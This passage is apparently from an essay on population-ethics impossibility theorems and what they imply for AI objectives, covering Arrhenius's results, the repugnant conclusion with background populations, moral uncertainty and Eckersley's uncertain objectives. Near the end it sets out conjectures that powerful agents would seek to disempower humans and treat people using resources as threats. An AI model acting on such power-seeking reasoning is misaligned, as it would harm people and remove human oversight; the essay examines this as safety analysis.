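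The levelling step also fails under MacAskill's Saturation View. The view may violate Egalitarian Dominance as well. In the nine-cell model, a thousand copies of a being from one corner cell, all at welfare 10, score about 4, while a thousand varied beings at welfare 9 score almost 9. A defender could answer that Egalitarian Dominance applies only when other things are equal, and they are not equal when one population is more varied.

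Violating a condition does not always lead to a terrible choice. If these four populations were the only feasible ones, the average, critical-level and variable-value maximizers would all choose Original. That would deny 1,000 people a small benefit and prevent a million mildly good lives, which few people would call a catastrophe. The theorem proves that every ranking contains some unwelcome comparison, but whether a maximizer acts on that comparison depends on the feasible set.

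Many people are willing to give up Dominance Addition, so Arrhenius's third theorem does without it. The theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance and Inequality Aversion and adds three conditions. First, adding good lives must be at least as good as adding bad ones, which rules out the sadistic conclusion. Second, for any existing population, adding some group of excellent lives must be at least as good as adding any number of barely good lives. Third, when the alternative is for everyone to have a barely good life, some number of excellent lives must be able to make up for one slightly bad life. No ranking satisfies all five conditions. The total rule violates the second new condition, and critical-level rules violate the first.

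A later paper, *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), replaces the requirement to avoid the repugnant conclusion with a weaker one, and the conditions still conflict. Accepting the repugnant conclusion is therefore not enough to satisfy all the other conditions.

### Ways to resist the theorems

Knutsson denies that population ethics has no satisfactory theory, and traces the disagreement to different moral judgments about whether a satisfactory theory must allow some people's happiness to make up for other people's suffering. Someone who rejects such trade-offs has no reason to accept the third theorem's condition about excellent lives and one slightly bad life.

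The second theorem involves no bad lives, so this reply doesn't affect it. An objective that counted only suffering would rank all four populations in the example equally, and so violate Egalitarian Dominance. Its maximizer would also prefer an empty world to any world in which anyone suffers.

Another reply is to deny an assumption behind several of the theorems, that a finite number of slight losses can lead from an excellent life to an awful one. Lexical views do this by treating some goods as superior to others, so that no amount of an inferior good can make up for the loss of a superior one. Budolfson and Spears discuss a version by Erik Carlson in which each person has two welfare figures, one for each kind of good. They object that, on such a view, it would be better to give one opera lover an extra minute of opera even if everyone else's life then consisted entirely of severe intestinal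 pain instead of plenty of muzak and potatoes. A defender could give avoiding severe pain the same priority as superior goods, but the same objection could then be made with milder pain.

The theorems also limit the comparison with edge instantiation. In the smiley-face story, the designer wants a definite outcome that the objective fails to describe. But no ranking can satisfy all four of Arrhenius's conditions, so a designer who wants one that does has no correct objective to find.

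One solution Yudkowsky considers is an agent whose objective covers everything people value. Such an objective could still violate one of the theorems' conditions. He also suggests agents that find only solutions people would not consider extreme, and agents that avoid large effects on anything people might care about. The theorems do not rule these out, because neither kind of agent has to act on a complete ranking of populations. Yudkowsky notes that nobody knows how to build either.

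### The repugnant conclusion with a background population

In Parfit's comparison, A and Z are each the whole population. Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, drop this restriction. On their definition, a ranking implies the repugnant conclusion if, for any number of excellent lives and any positive welfare level, however low, there is some background population to which adding enough lives at that level would be better than adding the excellent lives. The background can be empty, so Parfit's original case still counts.

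They prove that a large class of rankings implies this and something stronger, the very repugnant conclusion, in which any number of terrible lives accompany the barely good ones. Rankings in the class are impartial between people and meet two further conditions. The first, Aggregation, requires the influence of any fixed group to fade as enough people at a single welfare level join it. The second can take either of two forms, one of which ranks any population where everyone has the same positive welfare above any population where everyone has the same negative welfare. The total, average and variable-value rules all belong to the class.

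Suppose a million people exist at welfare −1 whatever the agent does. Adding 1,000 people at 100 brings average welfare to about −0.9. Adding two million people at 1 and 1,000 people at −100 brings it to about 0.3. The average rule ranks the second addition higher, and so does a variable-value rule, because it multiplies each average by a positive number and so preserves its sign. Adding enough barely good lives can always make the average positive, even when the excellent lives on offer are too few to do so.

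The average rule can even favour adding the poorer lives when the total rule does not. In Spears and Budolfson's example, ten people have a welfare level of −10, and the choice is between adding ten people at 9 and adding 10,000 people at one-millionth. The first addition raises the average to −0.5 and the second raises it to about −0.01, so the average rule favours the second. The total rule favours the first, which adds 90 units of welfare instead of 0.01.

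Spears and Budolfson argue that people distant in time or space make no difference to whether such a choice is repugnant. Every real choice has a background of people it doesn't affect, because nobody can change the lives of the dead. They conclude that if the original repugnant conclusion were enough to disqualify a ranking, their version would be too. Since so many rankings imply their version, they think neither version should disqualify a ranking.

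A defender of the average rule can deny that the two versions are the same conclusion. They are logically equivalent for any ranking that satisfies existence independence, the axiom that unaffected people never matter to a comparison. The total rule satisfies it, but the average rule does not. Spears and Budolfson say their argument does not require the axiom. Still, someone who thinks the value of a life depends on who else exists has little reason to accept that the background population is irrelevant to repugnance.

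Their definition also allows any background that produces the result. In the example with a million people at −1, adding the barely good lives turns a world that is bad on average into one that is good on average. Choosing Z replaces an excellent world with a drab one. Both cases trade quality for quantity, but a person could reasonably find only the second repugnant.

This reply is less useful to someone designing an agent, because the agent would act in a world with a particular background. Budolfson and Spears point out that if people in the future live better than people in the past, the average rule can favour a larger future population even if everyone in it is worse off than they otherwise would be. Suppose 100 billion past people had an average welfare of 10. A future of 100 billion people at 50 brings the average over all of history to 30, while a future of 400 billion at 45 brings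 it to 38. An average-welfare maximizer would choose the larger future, even though everyone still to come would have lower welfare.

Critical-level and rank-discounted rules fall outside the main theorem. Spears and Budolfson cover them with a wider definition of the repugnant conclusion, which includes tiny benefits to existing people as well as lives barely worth living. Someone maximizing welfare above a critical level of 10 would create 1,000 people at −100 instead of 1,000 people at 100 if this also gave one unit of welfare to each of just over 200,000 existing people. Someone maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person would make the same trade to raise that one person from −200 to −199.

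It is doubtful that these unpleasant implications are versions of Parfit's conclusion. In the first, small benefits add up until they outweigh great harms, and in the second, one person gets absolute priority. Spears and Budolfson acknowledge that both problems arise even when the number of people is fixed, and they take this as a reason to stop treating the repugnant conclusion as a special problem for population ethics.

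Their results still allow rules to differ in degree. Two rules can both imply some version of the repugnant conclusion, but one does so only with an unusual background population, while the other does so with none. A maximizer will meet some of these conditions far more often than others.

### Spreading credence over several views

If every view has a serious drawback, a designer might want an agent to give weight to several of them. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) examines maximizing expected moral value under this kind of uncertainty. Such an agent multiplies an option's score on each view by its credence in that view (the probability it assigns to the view being correct) and adds up the results.

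Suppose the agent gives credence *p* to the total rule and the rest to the average rule, and counts one unit of average welfare as worth *s* units of total welfare. A population of *N* people with average welfare *w* then scores

*p* × *N* × *w* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *w*.

Only the first term grows with the population. The expression equals *p* × *w* × (*N* + *K*), where *K* is *s* × (1 − *p*)/*p*. When *N* is much larger than *K*, the agent ranks populations almost exactly as the total rule does.

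One way to choose *s* is to make a benefit to everyone in a world of ten billion people count equally under both rules. Raising everyone's welfare by one unit adds ten billion to the total and one to the average, so *s* is ten billion. The next table shows how many lives at welfare 1 are then needed to match population A, which has ten billion lives at welfare 100.

| Credence in the total rule | Lives at 1 needed to match A |
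|---|---|
| 100% | 1 trillion |
| 50% | 2 trillion |
| 10% | 9.9 trillion |
| 1% | 99 trillion |
| 0.01% | 9,900 trillion |

Lower credence in the total rule raises the number of people needed for it to outweigh the other views, but some number is always enough. Greaves and Ord find the same pattern in several kinds of choice when the alternatives include variable-value views and views that count only people who already exist, or who will exist whatever the agent does. As the relevant population grows, the stakes under the total rule keep growing, while the stakes under the other views stay bounded.

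Spreading credence can also produce sudden changes in the chosen population instead of a compromise. Suppose *s* is 10 and the agent divides 100 units of resources among beings whose welfare is the logarithm of their share. With equal credence in the two rules, it creates one being with a welfare of 4.6, as the average rule would. If its credence in the total rule rises to 53 per cent, it creates 26 beings with a welfare of about 1.3 each. With equal credence but 10,000 units, it creates about 3,669 beings with a welfare of 1.0 each, only ten fewer than under the total rule alone.

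The result reverses the idea behind variable-value views, on which extra lives matter most when the population is small. Suppose that *s* is 1,000, credence is split equally and everyone has a welfare of 100. Adding one person with a welfare of 10 always raises the total by 10, but it lowers the average by less in a larger population. The agent would therefore reject the newcomer in a population of 100 but accept them in a population of 100,000.

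Critical-level views complicate the analysis because their stakes also grow without limit. Greaves and Ord show that an agent with credence in several critical levels acts as if it had a single level equal to their credence-weighted average. Credence of 40 per cent in the total rule and 10 per cent in a critical level of 10 has the same effect as credence of 50 per cent in a critical level of 2. No number of lives at 1 would then outrank A, but enough lives slightly above 2 would.

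### How to match the scales

All these results require comparing a unit of value on one view with a unit on another. Some philosophers think no such comparison is possible, in which case expected moral value is undefined. Greaves and Ord describe three ways to make the comparison. The first matches theories where their content overlaps, as the table does. The second uses only the structure of each theory's scores, for example by making the gap between the best and worst options equal for every theory. The third assumes that theories already have scores on a universal scale, so an agent can divide its credence among versions of the same theory that assign higher or lower stakes.

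The second approach can prevent the total rule from dominating the decision. If A and Z are the only options, the two rules have equal stakes however large Z is, so the agent follows whichever rule it has more credence in. An agent with 40 per cent credence in the total rule and 60 per cent in the average rule chooses A.

But irrelevant options can then change the choice. Suppose the agent can choose A or Z from the first table, with totals of 1,000 billion and 2,000 billion, or a third option with only one person, whose welfare is −9,900. Adding the third option stretches the average rule's scale from 99 points to 10,000. The difference between A and Z now takes up less than 1 per cent of that scale, but half of the total rule's scale. The agent switches to Z, although the new option ranks first under neither rule. Basing the scales on every possible population instead of the feasible ones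 would avoid this, but if a scale has no highest score, there is no gap between best and worst to match.

With content-based matching, the total rule might prevail at realistic population sizes. Greaves and Ord imagine that humanity will last another million years, with seven billion new people each century. Present people can give up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime welfare to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. The total rule favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. The agent should therefore make the sacrifice if its credence in the total rule is more than about 1 per cent of its credence in the other view. In their example of settling 100,000 planets, the ratio of strengths is 100 million rather than 99.

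Some readers will take these results as evidence against maximizing expected moral value. Greaves and Ord think this is most plausible for the repugnant conclusion itself, where, as in Pascal's mugging, a tiny credence in the total rule can decide the choice if Z is large enough. They compare the extinction case to buying home insurance, since nobody should be almost certain that the total rule is false. An agent could instead follow only the view it finds most credible, but if its credence is divided among many views, it may have 10 per cent credence in that view and 90 per cent credence that its choice is much worse than an alternative.

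Budolfson and Spears suggest testing a policy under many objectives without combining them. Their family of objectives multiplies average welfare above a critical level *c* by *N*^*α*, where *α* runs from 0 for the average rule to 1 for the total rule. If every reasonable pair of *c* and *α* favours the same policy, the choice of objective doesn't matter in practice. This may work for cutting carbon emissions, but it does not settle the choice among the populations in the first table. With *c* at zero, A is best when *α* is below about 0.74, B is best up to about 0.89, and Z is best above that. An agent with more options would probably find fewer cases in which all the objectives agree.

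### Uncertain objectives for AI systems

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley argues that theorems like Arrhenius's are a reason not to give precise utility functions to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives. A medical system that allocates doctors' time may already have to weigh length of life, quality of life and fertility against one another. Learning the objective from human feedback does not solve the problem, because any complete ranking the system learns must still violate one of the conditions.

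Eckersley proposes that such systems have uncertain objectives, and considers two kinds. The first leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Breaking a cycle requires at least two unranked pairs, because transitivity would settle a single one from the other comparisons. In the earlier example, if Original is at least as good as Raised, Raised is better than Levelled, and Levelled is at least as good as Enlarged, then Original is better than Enlarged. A system that leaves Original and Enlarged unranked must also leave at least one of those three comparisons open.

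The second kind assigns a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking rejects at least one comparison in a cycle, so the probabilities that each comparison is wrong must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of four, at least one comparison must therefore have a probability of 1/4 or more of being wrong. But a million people are almost certainly better off at 3 than at 2. If the system treats that comparison as certain, at least one of the other three must have a probability of 1/3 or more of being wrong.

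These bounds show how much uncertainty the theorems require, but they do not determine how an agent should act. Suppose an agent is two-thirds sure that Enlarged is better than Original, two-thirds sure that Levelled is better than Enlarged, certain that Raised is better than Levelled, and two-thirds sure that Original is better than Raised. If it always moved to the option that was more likely to be better, it would go from Original to Enlarged, then to Levelled, then to Raised, and then back to Original.

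Eckersley suggests choosing the option most likely to be best if it leads by a large enough margin, and otherwise asking for human supervision. The agent could also choose at random among options with enough support, so that it does not always sacrifice the same value. When outcomes are unranked, it could do nothing, search for a clearly better option or try to settle the question through research. Eckersley accepts that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing has consequences too, and a random choice could produce something like Z just as irreversibly as a deliberate one.

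The probabilities also don't measure how much better or worse an option is. An agent could choose an option that is 60 per cent likely to be slightly better, even though it is 40 per cent likely to be disastrously worse. Accounting for the size of each difference would fix this, but would bring back the problem of matching scales and the possibility that the total rule determines the choice.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others. A second conjecture is that agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

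The second conjecture offers limited reassurance if the agent is uncertain only about how to score populations. The total rule favours using extra resources for more beings, and the average rule favours using them to make one being better off. An agent unsure which rule is right would still want the resources, and might regard humans who were using them as a threat under either rule. Uncertainty would protect people better if some of the possible objectives gave weight to their freedom or right to decide.

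The specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models list several values and do not tell the models to maximize total welfare. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, names faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model that follows either company's document is not instructed to fill the world with barely good lives. But a government could still ask such a model to compare population policies, and no complete ranking it gave could satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions.
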